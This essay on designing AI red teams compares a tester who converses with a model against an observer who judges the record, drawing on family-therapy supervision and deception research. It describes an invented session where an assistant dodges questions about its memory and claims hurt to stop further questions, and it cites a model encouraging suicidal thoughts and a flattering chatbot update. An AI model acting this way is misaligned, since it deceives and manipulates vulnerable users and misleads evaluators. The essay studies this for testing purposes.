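# Splitting AI Red Teams into Engaged Interlocutors and Detached Observers

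## The two roles and the therapy practices behind them

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to US military exercises in which some of a force's own members played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists borrowed the term, and AI developers took it from them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a working definition for large language models, in which people interact with the model under test to help uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. Beyond that, the field has no agreed scope, structure or standard of assessment.

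In interactive red teaming, a tester takes on a role and talks with the model, sometimes for hours, to try to bring out harmful or deceptive behaviour that a single question might not reveal. This appears to be a minority practice. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), only three practitioners reported developing techniques for multi-turn conversations, though those three thought such conversations were closer to real use.

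The person who holds the conversation may also have to grade it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reproduces an instruction sheet from KAIST, a South Korean university, for testers looking for stereotypes about the country's regional universities. Under these instructions, testers make the AI produce something harmful over several turns and then judge how harmful it was. A team could instead split the job between an engaged interlocutor, who talks with the model, and a detached observer, who judges the conversation without taking part, either live or afterwards. A transcript reader is a detached observer who sees only the written record after the conversation is over. Family therapists have divided their work along similar lines since the 1950s, when they began seating colleagues behind one-way mirrors.

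### What a long conversation does to each side

Conversation can change how a model behaves. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default character as a helpful assistant. They had other AI systems play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near the default when discussing coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations with a troubled user and in philosophical conversations about AI. In one case study, a model encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

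The user's latest message strongly predicted where the model's next response would land on this scale, but only weakly predicted the change from the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. If they are right, a tester whose tone softens over an hour would also shift the model's responses, making it hard to separate changes in the tester from changes in the model. However, no humans played the users in these 100-conversation runs, and all three models were well behind the frontier by late 2026.

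Pendse and colleagues call red teaming "interactional labor" because testers help create the disturbing material, whereas content moderators only review it. They cite interviews and press accounts in which red teamers describe guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, although they all knew they were talking to a program. (Testers in an Anthropic study, by contrast, felt positively about the work.) They also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed bodily signs of stress despite knowing that the learner was not real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text. These studies recorded distress, but they did not test whether a distressed or charmed tester also judges a model less accurately.

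Blake Lemoine is the best-known example of a tester whose view changed during the work. Tiku (2022) interviewed him for the Washington Post in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. Lemoine had signed up to check LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, for discriminatory or hateful language. After conversations with it about religion, rights and personhood, he concluded that it was a person, and said he had reached this conclusion as a priest, not a scientist. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, read a shortened version of the document in which he presented the conversations, and saw a computer program. But she had already warned in print about the illusion that such programs are people, so the two differed in more than their roles. Lemoine's manner of talking had also helped to produce the evidence that persuaded him. When Tiku tried LaMDA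 herself, it gave mechanical answers until he coached her on how to address it, after which the dialogue flowed.

### An invented session

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new assistant encourages dependence in lonely people and whether it is honest with them about its limits. The tester, Ruth, plays Martin, a 58-year-old man who has moved to an unfamiliar town after a divorce. The assistant keeps no memory between sessions. Ruth knows this, and the assistant's instructions include it.

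In a dull first half hour, the assistant suggests a walking group. At around forty minutes it compliments Martin on his honesty, and Ruth, who based him partly on a bad year of her own, notices that she is pleased. A little after the hour it says that most of its conversations are shallow and that this one is different. Ruth has Martin ask whether it will remember him tomorrow, and it replies that some conversations leave a mark. When he asks again, it says it would rather not spoil the evening with technicalities, and Ruth types "evasive" in her notes. The third time, it says the question hurts a little, so Ruth has Martin apologise and he doesn't ask again. By the end of the second hour her notes read "doesn't want to upset him". On the form she rates its honesty as acceptable, with some vagueness, because she thinks a blunt answer would have been unkind to a man in Martin's state.

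That rating might be defensible, but one would also expect it if the assistant had manipulated her, that is, influenced her by deception or by bypassing her judgment instead of giving her reasons.

Her colleague Tomas has watched the text arrive on a second screen, with Ruth's notes beside it. He can see that Martin asked three times and never got the true answer, which was simple. He can also see that the third dodge came with a claim of hurt, that the questions stopped right after it, and that Ruth's notes went from an accusation to an excuse without any new fact.

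Tomas can't tell whether the apology marks the moment when Ruth softened or whether she stayed in role on purpose to keep the assistant talking, and she may not be sure herself. The compliments he read were meant for her, so he has little idea how strong their pull was, which matters if the company is worried about that pull on real users. He also can't tell from the screen why the assistant dodged. A strategy for holding a user's attention and a habit of soothing talk picked up in training could produce the same words, and Ruth is no better placed to tell them apart. Nobody knows what a fourth, blunter question would have revealed.

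### Countertransference

Ruth may have had the kind of reaction therapists call countertransference. NCBI's *Countertransference*, an entry in a US government index of medical terms, defines it as a therapist's conscious or unconscious emotional reaction to the patient, which may interfere with treatment. Psychoanalysts now often use the word more broadly. IPA's *Countertransference*, from the dictionary of the International Psychoanalytical Association, allows it to cover all of the analyst's feelings, thoughts and attitudes towards the patient. Ruth's warmth is a possible source of error under the narrow definition, but the broader one leaves room for also treating it as information about how the assistant affects the people who talk to it.

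*Rethinking treatment failures. Research on a group of Italian psychotherapists* used a questionnaire that sorts such reactions into nine types. Of the 59 therapists, 39 percent mainly felt helpless or inadequate, 32 percent mainly felt parental and protective, and about 14 percent mainly felt hostile. None came out as mainly "special/overinvolved", the type that perhaps fits Ruth best, but the therapists were rating themselves, and overinvolvement may be hard to notice in oneself. According to *Countertransference in the treatment of patients with eating disorders*, the anger, fear and helplessness that these patients arouse can lead to overinvolvement, but also to a strong wish for control or an impulse to act. A tester's reaction could likewise lead to harshness instead of leniency. For example, a tester whom the model had irritated for two hours might mark it down unfairly.

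### From the mirror to the reflecting team

For much of the twentieth century, a supervisor learned about a therapy session only from the trainee's account of it. This is the simplest form of delayed supervision, in which feedback comes after the session and is based on a report or recording. *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training* (Böhm, Lindorfer and Sternek, 2026) cites studies in which beginners gave distorted or incomplete accounts, and others in which a significant proportion of trainees admitted hiding suspected mistakes from their supervisors out of uncertainty and shame.

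Family therapists began using the one-way mirror in the 1950s. The therapist sat with the family in a lit room while the supervisor, often with a group of trainees, watched from the other side of the glass. At first, supervisors could see errors but had no good way to correct them. *Computer Monitor Supervision* (Scherl and Haley, 2000) describes the remedies that followed in live supervision, where a supervisor watches a session and can give guidance during it. Each remedy brought the supervision a little closer to the conversation. A supervisor could walk in, or knock and call the trainee out, which rescued trainees in difficulty but interrupted the session and showed the family that their therapist needed help. A telephone between the two rooms allowed a brief instruction, such as to stop ignoring the father. An earpiece, or "bug-in-the-ear", kept the advice private, but it tempted supervisors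 to talk too much, and trainees' eyes glazed over as they tried to listen to two people at once.

Written prompts, or "bug-in-the-eye", replace the supervisor's voice with a screen that faces the therapist and not the client. In the version that Scherl and Haley tried, the supervisor composed a message, a trainee typed it in large capitals, and it stayed on a monitor in the therapy room until the therapist had clearly read it. They sent between six and 21 messages in each of eight sessions, most of them seven to nine words long, such as "Pay them some compliments on their progress." Therapists usually acted within seconds, but sometimes a message came too late to use or the therapist misunderstood it. In one session a client managed to read the screen and repeated a few of the messages word for word to his partner. The trainees much preferred the monitor to knocks and calls, but this was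 a single class with no comparison group. Machuca, Johnson and Moro (2016), in *Tablet-Assisted Live Supervision*, describe the same arrangement with a pair of tablets, again from experience in their own clinic, and stress that the therapist decides when, how and whether to use a prompt.

In all of these arrangements, the people being observed did not hear the observers' opinions. In the family therapy tradition that the Milan Associates helped to found, the team developed hypotheses about the family and planned interventions for the interviewer to deliver. *Reflecting Teamwork as Definitional Ceremony* (White, 1995) recalls that the family never saw the team. The Norwegian psychiatrist Tom Andersen grew uneasy with this practice. *Using Reflecting Teams in Clinical Training* (Paré, 1999) reports that he thought it was disrespectful to tell families what the experts had seen, as if the families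 knew less about themselves than the team did. He was also troubled that the hidden observers sometimes slipped into what he described as "nasty words". In 1985 he and his colleagues let a family listen to the observers' discussion.

Andersen set out the method in *The reflecting team* (1987). The interviewer talks with the family while the team watches from behind the screen. With the family's permission, the interviewer then asks the team what they noticed, and the family and interviewer watch and listen as the team discusses it. The interviewer then asks the family to comment on what they heard. The cycle can run more than once in a session. Paré allows 30 to 40 minutes for the interview, about ten for the team and ten for the family's response, with four to six people on the team. *The Reflecting Team in Family Therapy*, a chapter of a South African thesis, collects Andersen's ground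 rules. Team members form no hypothesis before they meet the family. They speak tentatively and to one another, so that the family can stop listening if it wishes. They may comment on anything they heard but not on everything they saw.

### Five choices inside the word "observer"

A proposal to "add an observer" to a red team leaves most of the design open. The clinical arrangements differ in at least five ways, and a team can decide each one separately.

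One question is whether the observer works live or after a delay. Böhm and colleagues think that live observation has a large advantage over a therapist's report and a smaller one over tapes and transcripts, which capture less nonverbal communication. A typed conversation with a model has no face or voice to observe. A transcript reader gets every word and can go back and count the evasions, but loses the pace of the conversation, because the forty flat minutes before the first compliment take perhaps three to read.

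In red teaming, the observer may be hidden from the model, from the interlocutor, or from both. Therapy has moved towards openness. Machuca and colleagues tell clients about the supervisor, ask for their consent and offer an introduction. A red team has reason to hide the observer from the model, because a model that detects an audience may behave differently. Andersen found that his teams became more respectful once the family could hear them. This suits a family in distress, but a red-team observer who becomes more respectful because the interlocutor is listening may leave out criticism that the team needs.

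Live observers also differ in whether they can intervene. The first supervisors behind the mirror watched live but could do nothing until the session ended. If Tomas had been able to send Ruth a prompt ("Ask it again whether it remembers you"), the team might have had its answer, but he would also have helped shape the conversation he was there to judge.

The material the observer receives matters at least as much. Tomas could recognise the dodge only because he knew the assistant had no memory. A team might show its observer only the transcript, or add the tester's notes, the brief for Martin's character, or records that Ruth never saw, such as the assistant's written-out reasoning. Mitchell had an abridged text that Lemoine had put together to make a case.

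The last question is whether the observer commits to a view before hearing the interlocutor's. Clinical practice varies. Böhm and colleagues have the trainee therapist speak before the observers, because they want trainees to develop an "inner supervisor." Paré forbids talking behind the glass because he thinks comments and hypotheses contaminate listening, and he reports that a silent team arrives at more varied views. His rule keeps the observers from influencing one another but does not address the therapist's influence on them. Neither practice is based on a measured comparison. A red team that wanted two independent verdicts would have Tomas write his down before Ruth said anything about the session.

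### Where the analogy stops

A therapist tries to help a client, who has usually agreed to the arrangement and can object to it, whereas a red teamer tests a system and has no duty to treat it. The red teamer may also deceive the system from the first line, as Ruth does when she poses as Martin. Pendse and colleagues describe red teamers as using conversational subversion and manipulation to force harmful output, so an engaged interlocutor may be manipulating the system while trying to detect manipulation by it. Clinical training does not prepare anyone for that. The rules that keep a reflecting team kind and tentative exist to protect the family, and they have no obvious use when observers discuss whether a model lied.

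Supervision also has a different purpose. A supervisor is there to teach the therapist as well as to protect the client, whereas a detached observer is there to reach a correct verdict. Supervisors are usually senior to the therapist, but an observer may have no more experience than the interlocutor. *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training* (Maaß, Kühne and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on live supervision as a way to improve training, which is a different question from whether onlookers are better at spotting deception.

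The inference from feeling to cause is also weaker than in therapy. A therapist who feels protective has some reason, from long experience of other people, to ask what in the client invites protection. Ruth's warmth is evidence of how the assistant affects one person who talks to it for two hours, but poor evidence of what, if anything, the assistant was aiming at.

A therapist can't return a client to the sixty-fifth minute of a session and try another question, but a red team can do the equivalent if it has saved the conversation and can still run the same version of the assistant. It can go back to the point where Martin first asked about tomorrow, ask the question bluntly, and repeat this twenty times.

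## The case for judging from outside the conversation

A red team that can replay a conversation from any point still has to know which point to replay. Ruth, the tester in the invented session, thought nothing had gone wrong in the sixty-fifth minute, so she would have had no reason to revisit it. People who favour outside judges start from the problem that taking part in a conversation can hide the moments that most need a second look.

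In *Interventive Interviewing*, Tomm, a psychiatrist in Calgary, describes a follow-up session with a married couple who told him they had not argued for several weeks. After a lively talk about this, he asked what problems they would like to discuss that day, and they drifted into a bitter argument over which of them needed more therapy. Tomm privately decided that the improvement had been unstable and went back to treating the marriage. He was "completely blind" to his own part in the relapse until a colleague pointed it out on the videotape.

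Tomm concedes in a footnote that one could also say the couple had never really worked through their difficulties. He chose to regard his question as a mistake to make himself more careful in future. So the colleague gave him an explanation he hadn't thought of, but nobody established that it was right.

### How a family absorbs its therapist

Structural family therapists, who treat a person's symptoms as part of the way the family is organised, expected a family to give the therapist a place in its existing quarrels and alliances. They called this induction. Braulio Montalvo, who belonged to this school, developed live supervision with Salvador Minuchin and Jay Haley and wrote an early and influential paper on it in 1973. According to *Through the One-Way Mirror*, a memoir in Psychotherapy Networker of the clinic where Montalvo and Minuchin taught, every treatment room had a mirror and a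 telephone link.

When two members of a troubled family fall out or form an alliance, a third tends to step in, forming a triangle. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, one person in a family of two parents, two children and four grandparents may belong to 21 of these triangles at once, because the other seven people make 21 pairs. A therapist who joins as a ninth person could belong to 28. Closely connected families also tend to absorb anything new, according to the review, including whatever the therapist does to disturb them.

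It also describes Minuchin's work with a fifteen-year-old girl who had anorexia. He arranged lunch for the family and watched from behind the screen. The mother reasoned with the girl about eating, while the father ordered her to eat because he said so. Deciding for herself meant being disloyal to her father, and obeying meant being disloyal to her mother. A therapist at the table who praised either parent would have taken a side in the quarrel that trapped her. Minuchin could watch the pattern before going in to try to break it.

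The Milan team thought of a family as playing a game with its own rules. Massimo Schinco, who trained in their school, explains in the European Family Therapy Association's *The Milan Team (when they were together till 1980)* that these rules kept the game repeating and only a countermove by the therapists could stop it. A therapist who had begun to play by the rules would struggle to make that move. While two of the four members sat with the family, the other two watched from behind the mirror. Tomm reports that the observers assessed the therapist's conduct as well as the family's, and called the therapist out of the room if they wanted a significant change in approach.

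The team's guide to interviewing, *Hypothesizing--circularity--neutrality* (1980), made neutrality one of its three principles. As Tomm describes it, a neutral interviewer avoids being attracted to or repelled by anything the client says or does. He admits that nobody can manage this completely, because every action favours something. The closest a person can come is to do nothing, but if the family expects a response, silence is also a response. An observer behind glass doesn't have this problem, because the family isn't waiting for the observer to speak.

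However, the Milan team did not treat the observers' view as final. Umberta Telfener, who watched them for three days in 1981, recalls that all four discussed hypotheses until one proposal seemed right. If they could not agree, the person responsible for the case, usually the therapist, had the last word.

Hoffman (1987), in *Fundamentos de la terapia familiar*, the Spanish edition of her 1981 history of family therapy, compared the arrival of the one-way mirror to the discovery of the telescope. She also drew on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had written about the advantages of having two eyes, two hands and two halves of the brain. The mirror gave therapy two seats, so one person could take a position and another could comment on it or revise it. Because either eye alone gives little depth, the analogy supports having both seats more than it supports trusting the person behind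 the glass.

A review of Hoffman's book in The New York Review of Books accepted that a third person could usefully monitor the therapist but called her larger claim naive. An observer who leaves the room still relies on their own concepts. If Ruth and Tomas learned red teaming from the same manual, he will probably overlook whatever it taught her to overlook. Andersen argued more modestly in *The reflecting team* that a stuck family needs new ideas and that people who have been watching may have some.

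There is a little experimental evidence that outsiders help with stuck cases. *Milan Systemic Family Therapy* (Carr, 1991) reviews a trial by Green and Herget in which eleven therapists each picked two current cases, matched for difficulty. One of the two, chosen at random, got a two-hour consultation with a Milan-style team. After one month and after three years, the families who had the consultation had moved further towards their own goals than the others. The effect sizes ran from 0.82 to 1.29 standard deviations, which is large for psychotherapy research.

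But the groups were tiny. Carr's percentages work out to six of eleven families making at least moderate progress after a month, compared with four of eleven in the comparison group. After three years, the figures were seven of eight and five of eight. The comparison families continued their usual therapy, so the gain might have come from two extra hours of attention. The trial also didn't measure whether the team had noticed anything the therapist had missed. In a larger trial by Simpson, with 87 families at a child psychiatry department, Milan therapy with a four-person team relieved symptoms about as well as the department's standard treatment and improved how the families functioned slightly more.

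### Blind spots and omissions

Psychoanalysts instead attributed the participant's errors to unconscious conflict. Freud introduced the term countertransference in 1910 for a patient's effect on the analyst's unconscious feelings, and he wanted analysts to recognise it in themselves and overcome it. Two years later he took up Wilhelm Stekel's phrase "blind spot" for the way an analyst's unresolved repressions impair perception. If Freud was right, telling therapists to be careful won't help much, because the conflict that distorts their view also stops them noticing the distortion.

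Freud's remedy for analysts' blind spots was for them to undergo analysis themselves. An observer is a different remedy for the same problem. Tomas has blind spots too, but they need not be the same as Ruth's, since he did not live through the bad year that she drew on for Martin.

A supervisor who hears about a session only from the therapist gets an account with these gaps, plus any that the therapist leaves on purpose. When Nicholas Ladany and colleagues surveyed 108 trainee therapists in 1996, about 97 percent said they had withheld something from their supervisor, with an average of eight things each. The most common omission was a negative reaction to the supervisor, but 44 percent had kept back a clinical mistake. In 2010 Mehr, Ladany and Caskie asked 204 trainees about a single supervision session, and 84 percent had withheld something from it. These surveys could count only the omissions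 that trainees knew about and were willing to admit to researchers, so they leave out errors like Tomm's, which a therapist can't report because he hasn't noticed them.

Even an honest participant can give an incomplete account. Psychotherapy Networker's *The New Supervision* (2021) argues that nobody's report of an encounter with another person is ever the full picture. One graduate of a New York programme told the magazine that no one there was ever required to watch her work with a client. The article gives opinions and personal histories but no figures on how common this is.

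Red teams can remedy this more easily than clinics could, because they can keep the full log of a typed session, with time stamps that show the pauses. Trainee nondisclosure is therefore a strong reason not to rely on Ruth's rating form or summary, but it does little to justify seating someone beside her. The log doesn't record what she thought but didn't type, such as why she had Martin apologise.

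The same article gives supervisors reason to doubt that distance makes them more objective. A Black clinician recalled that when she discussed her work with a Black family, her white supervisor called his perspective "more objective" than hers. She thought he was missing the cultural gap between the family and the health and education systems it had to deal with. He acknowledged her view only after a white colleague backed her up at a meeting. On her account, he was further from the family than she was and understood it less well.

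### Interpersonal deception theory

David Buller and Judee Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory, set out in 1996, deals directly with lying, which was not these therapists' main concern. It suggests how taking part in a conversation could make a person easier to deceive. *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, by Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, restates the theory before testing part of it. The theory's first proposition is that what deceivers and their listeners think and do varies with how interactive the setting is. A conversation is highly interactive when each message depends on the one before, both sides send and receive messages and influence each other over time, and all of this happens without delay.

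People in a conversation have to follow what the other person says while planning their own words, taking turns, managing the topic and showing that they are listening. They also tend to develop what Burgoon and colleagues call mutuality, a sense of connection that shows in matched postures and rhythms of speech. Once two people fall into such a routine, the conversation takes less thought. Burgoon and colleagues cite studies in which people talking face to face judged each other more leniently, and as more truthful, than observers did.

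The deceiver also gets feedback, and can repair the story at once after seeing a doubtful look. Deceivers sometimes let the listener lead, and the listener may then help them by filling gaps with plausible explanations. Burgoon and colleagues accept that conversation is hard work for liars too, and that lying at the same time may make them clumsy at first, but they expect the growing rapport and the chance to improve to outweigh this.

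Together with the therapists' claims, this gives an argument for an outside judge:

1. Holding a conversation uses up attention that the participant needs for judging it.
2. Conversation builds rapport, and rapport makes the participant lenient.
3. The participant starts to follow the conversation's unspoken rules and to explain away its gaps.
4. The deceiver adjusts to the participant's reactions.
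5. An observer has no turns to take and no rapport to protect, and the deceiver is not adjusting to the observer.
6. An observer will therefore judge the conversation more accurately.

### What carries over to an AI model

The attention premise applies only partly to typed conversations. Much of the burden that Burgoon and colleagues describe comes from having to respond quickly, and a tester who types can think for ten minutes before replying. A spoken conversation with a model would bring back most of that time pressure. Even when typing, Ruth has to keep Martin's story consistent and plan her next question, so she is busier than Tomas. She could catch some of what she missed by rereading the log the next morning, when she no longer has to play Martin.

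Rapport carries over less well, at least on the evidence behind the theory. In the studies that Burgoon and colleagues cite, people who met face to face judged more leniently than comparison groups that included both observers and people who communicated through a medium. A tester at a keyboard may therefore already have some of an observer's detachment, since she can't match the assistant's posture or nod along with it. But Burgoon and colleagues also list "humanlike" agents among the features that may affect how interactive an exchange is, and Lemoine became convinced through typed conversation that LaMDA was a person.

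The premise about rules and gaps also applies to text conversations, and it fits Ruth's session closely. After the assistant claimed to be hurt, not asking again became an unstated rule, and Ruth supplied a charitable explanation for the assistant's vagueness. A model has no family history to draw a tester into, but the two can form habits over two hours of text. Tomas could read those habits without having helped to form them.

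Adjustment to feedback also occurs in models, though in a changed form. A model's replies depend on what the tester has just typed, and Lu and colleagues found this dependence to be strong in the models they studied. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive. If training has shaped it to please people, it might respond to annoyance with an apology and a change of subject, which could affect the tester much as deliberate deception would. The part of the theory about nervous gestures, stiff posture and halting speech doesn't apply. The assistant also gets less feedback than a person would, since it can't see Ruth frown and she can choose what to reveal.

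This adjustment less clearly favours the observer. When the assistant smooths over an awkward answer, Tomas reads the smoothed version too, so he has an advantage only to the extent that it was tailored to Ruth. A compliment to Martin on his honesty probably influences Tomas less than Ruth, but a plausible false statement about how the assistant's memory works could fool them both, unless one of them had the specification.

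Even if the first five premises were true, the conclusion about accuracy would not follow. Leniency depends on a judge's threshold, which is how much suspicion the judge needs before calling something deceptive. An observer could have a lower threshold than Ruth without being better at discrimination, the ability to tell lies from truths. That observer would catch more of the assistant's evasions but also mark down more of its honest answers.

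## The case for judging from inside the conversation

Freud advised analysts to reflect the patient like a mirror and to work with a surgeon's lack of emotion, and for decades many took him literally. In 1950 the London psychoanalyst Paula Heimann argued in "On Counter-Transference" that an analyst's feelings are among the most important tools of the work. She used countertransference in its broad sense and called it an instrument of research into the patient's unconscious.

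Helmut Thomä and Horst Kächele, in their textbook *Psychoanalytic Practice* (1987), explain how she thought the instrument worked. The analyst lets a feeling arise without acting on it, then compares it with what the patient is saying and doing. If a patient talks cheerfully about a new job and the analyst grows uneasy, the mismatch is a reason to go back over what the patient said.

Heimann also made a much stronger claim, that the countertransference is "the patient's creation". If that held for red teaming, the assistant would have caused the warmth Ruth felt towards it, and her bad year would not have contributed. Some trainees accepted Heimann's claim, and by 1960 she was complaining that they based interpretations on "feeling", cited her paper in support, and seemed unwilling to test the results against what had happened in the session. She now called for such tests. In 1980 she told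 Thomä she was amazed that she had ever called the countertransference the patient's creation.

Thomä and Kächele object that nobody had shown how to get from an analyst's feelings to reliable knowledge of a patient. They point out that Heimann's countertransference and the "empathy" of another analyst, Heinz Kohut, were closely related tools but led to completely different statements about a patient's unconscious.

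Heinrich Racker, an analyst in Buenos Aires, divided these reactions into two kinds in the 1950s. In a concordant identification, the analyst feels what the patient feels. In a complementary identification, the analyst feels what someone important in the patient's life felt, such as an exasperated parent. Racker warned against treating either as infallible. An analyst's anger might mean that the patient wants to provoke it, or that the patient feels guilty. According to the encyclopedia entry *Transference and Countertransference*, he considered the analyst's reactions decisive for understanding the patient, but thought that hostile or sexual ones interfered with the work.

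Concordant identification is of little use to a red team, because nobody knows whether the assistant has feelings that Ruth could share. Complementary identification applies better, since it concerns the position that one party's behaviour puts the other in. By saying that the question hurt, the assistant put Ruth in the position of someone being unkind, as it would have done to a real Martin.

### Do clinicians' reactions track their patients?

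The best-known test is *Countertransference Phenomena and Personality Pathology in Clinical Practice* (Betan, Heim and colleagues, 2005), in which 181 psychiatrists and clinical psychologists in North America each described one randomly selected patient. They recorded the patient's symptoms of personality disorder and filled in a questionnaire about their own thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards that patient. When they agreed to take part, they didn't know that countertransference was one of the topics.

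The answers fell into eight groups, including feeling overwhelmed, helpless, protective or mistreated. Betan and colleagues had predicted which groups would go with which disorders, and most of their predictions held. Clinicians tended to feel protective towards anxious patients, and overwhelmed and helpless with dramatic or erratic ones. The researchers had also predicted that odd or eccentric patients would make clinicians feel criticised and disengaged, but clinicians felt only criticised. The same eight groups appeared when the researchers excluded all 73 psychodynamic clinicians, so the groups probably don't come from belief in psychodynamic theory.

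The links were modest, though. With the other disorders held constant, narcissistic traits correlated at 0.30 with the clinician's disengagement, and borderline traits correlated at 0.23 with overinvolvement. The squares of these correlations are the shares of variation the paired measures have in common, about 9 percent and 5 percent. A therapist who diagnosed narcissism from boredom alone would often be wrong. Only about one in ten of the invited clinicians took part.

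Colli, Tanzilli and colleagues repeated the study in Italy with 203 clinicians and a response rate of about 81 percent (*Patient Personality and Therapist Response*, 2014). They again found distinct reactions to different disorders, and the pattern held among the 100 cognitive-behavioural therapists alone. Therapists felt less criticised or mistreated by patients who functioned better (a correlation of −0.43). In a third study, Gazzillo, Lingiardi and colleagues (2015) asked 148 Italian clinicians about one patient each and also found that emotional responses varied with the severity and type of the patient's disorder.

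Two of the Italian descriptions are close to a red team's concerns. Therapists of antisocial patients often felt "used or manipulated". Therapists of borderline patients felt, more than with most patients, that they had been pulled into something without realising it until the session was over. However, Colli and colleagues compiled these descriptions from questionnaire items in the relevant groups of reactions, and didn't check whether anyone had actually manipulated the therapist.

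In all three studies, each clinician also described both the patient and their own reaction to the patient. A therapist who feels used may rate a patient as more antisocial because of that feeling. Colli and colleagues left one to three weeks between the two questionnaires, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. And because each clinician described only one patient, we can't tell from the data how much of a reaction came from the clinician. The studies do support a weaker version of Heimann's idea, in which reactions carry some information about the patient but also reflect many other things.

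### Asking the question

The clinical studies concern what a participant feels, but a participant can also act. When the assistant told Martin that some conversations leave a mark, Ruth could follow up at once. A transcript reader who notices a question nobody asked can only write it down. Judges in a displaced Turing test have the same limit, because they read someone else's conversation to decide whether a human or a machine took part.

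A live observer is less restricted, because an observer can suggest a question. In *You Tell Me*, Stern, a psychiatrist, describes sitting with a psychiatry resident as she used an AI tool he had built to help supervise residents. The tool asked her what she was not letting herself think about. She bristled, because the question pushed past what she had just said. Stern told her to type "you tell me". The tool then stated, as settled fact, what she wasn't letting herself think, which he had built it not to do.

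The person in the conversation reacted first, and the person beside her supplied the question that exposed the fault. This is a single anecdote, and Stern was hardly detached. He had designed the tool, was also irked, and alone decided that its answer was a fault.

An observer's suggestions work better in text than in speech. Some of the on-screen prompts that Scherl and Haley sent to therapists arrived too late to use, but Ruth can leave the assistant waiting while she reads a message from Tomas. A live observer in a typed session therefore removes most of the participant's advantage in asking questions. A team with only a transcript reader can recover some of that ability to ask questions by returning to a saved point in the conversation. Neither arrangement easily replaces the many small choices that brought the conversation to that point, since Ruth writes every message and Tomas might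 suggest only five in an evening.

Someone who can ask a question also may not ask it. Ruth could have asked hers a fourth time but didn't. Stern thinks people can challenge an AI system bluntly because it has no feelings to hurt, and the resident did so after he told her to, but Ruth had nobody to tell her to.

### Pressure that leaves little trace

Tomas could see that Martin apologised after the assistant said it was hurt. Suppose instead that Ruth had changed the subject. A reader of the log would see a tester moving to the next item on her list, and only Ruth would know that she had wanted to ask again and felt she couldn't. Sometimes a tester can report only a feeling. In 2025, some of OpenAI's testers sensed that a ChatGPT update was slightly off, and the company later withdrew it because it flattered users.

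One objection is that the feeling may come from the tester. McCracken, McClanahan and colleagues interviewed eight psychologists 127 times, immediately after their sessions with eight clients. They traced the psychologists' reactions to family issues, personal needs and values, and cultural issues, as well as matters specific to the therapy. Ruth's bad year would fit in that list.

Barreto and Matos propose a model of countertransference that separates subjective reactions, which come mostly from the therapist, from objective ones, which come mostly from the patient. They offer it as a guide for practice, but a therapist with one patient in the room has no sure way to tell the two apart. A red team has a better chance, because several testers can talk to the same model and each tester can talk to several models. If six testers all grow reluctant to press one assistant but not two others,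 the reluctance probably has something to do with that assistant. If one tester grows reluctant with all three and her colleagues with none, it probably has to do with her. If she is the only one affected, and only by one assistant, the team still shouldn't dismiss the result, since some of the company's users will resemble her.

Another reply is that onlookers have feelings too. Tanzilli, Trentini and colleagues (2022), in *Therapist reactions to patient personality*, showed 14 male therapists scenes of fictional therapy sessions from the television series *In Treatment*. How criticised or sexually attracted the therapists felt varied depending on whether they were watching a narcissistic, a histrionic or a depressed patient. The sample is tiny, and the three characters differ in many ways besides their diagnoses. But the paper also cites earlier studies that used written cases or recordings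 and found broadly similar links between disorders and reactions. Some of a patient's emotional effect evidently extends to people outside the conversation.

An observer's feelings are not necessarily a good substitute for the interlocutor's. In some psychoanalytic seminars, a group hears about a colleague's case and treats its own reactions as reflecting the absent patient. Rolf Klüwer, who studied such groups, claimed that they grasp what is going on between patient and analyst faster than the analyst does. Thomä and Kächele reply that he assumes what he needs to prove. The group has only second-hand information, and in practice a persuasive leader decides which of its many reactions relate to the patient. Any unease Tomas feels while reading the log needs checking as much as Ruth's warmth does.

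The value of a felt reaction depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know whether the assistant makes lonely people reluctant to press it, Ruth's reluctance is one instance of the effect, though she is a professional who was only playing a lonely person. The team can't use her reluctance to determine whether the assistant said something false, only to decide where to look.

As the Italian therapists' remark about noticing too late suggests, a tester who feels no pressure in the sixty-fifth minute may recognise it after logging off. A team that wants this kind of evidence should therefore ask for it again after the session.

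### Knowing what the tester meant to do

Tomas couldn't tell whether Martin's apology was a tactic, and the answer determines what the rest of the session tested. If Ruth apologised to see whether the assistant would use the apology to draw Martin closer, she was deliberately testing that for the next twenty minutes. If she apologised because she felt bad, she had stopped testing the assistant.

Ruth can report her intention afterwards, but she may get it wrong, because people tend to find good reasons for what they have already done, such as "I was staying in role." She could write down a plan first, such as asking about memory until the assistant gives a clear answer, and asking once more if it objects. Tomas could then see whether she had departed from the plan, and roughly when. A plan can't anticipate everything in a two-hour conversation, so she might also type a few words of explanation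 before sending an important message, though this would interrupt her and add to her workload.

Knowing the intention can also mislead Ruth, because she may not notice that her words were ambiguous. If Martin had asked "Will you still be here for me tomorrow?", Ruth might have meant to ask about memory and marked a cheerful yes as a lie, while the assistant could have thought he was asking whether the service would be running. Tomas, like the assistant, has only the words, so he is better placed to notice that the question was unfair. He should probably judge the exchange before he reads what Ruth meant by it.

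### How both cases could be right

The arguments for outside and inside judges conflict only if both judges are looking for the same things. Tomas may be better at noticing contradictions, unanswered questions, and changes in Ruth, while Ruth may be better at noticing that a reply made her want to stop asking questions. If so, a team that chose only one of them as its judge would miss some of what the other would notice.

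An experiment could test this using versions of an assistant with and without known faults. Some would contradict themselves about a plain fact. Others would discourage questions by claiming to be hurt, and the researchers would first confirm with a separate group of ordinary users that this stops people from asking. A third set would have neither fault, to show how often judges raise false alarms. The interlocutor and the observer would each write down a verdict before speaking to each other.

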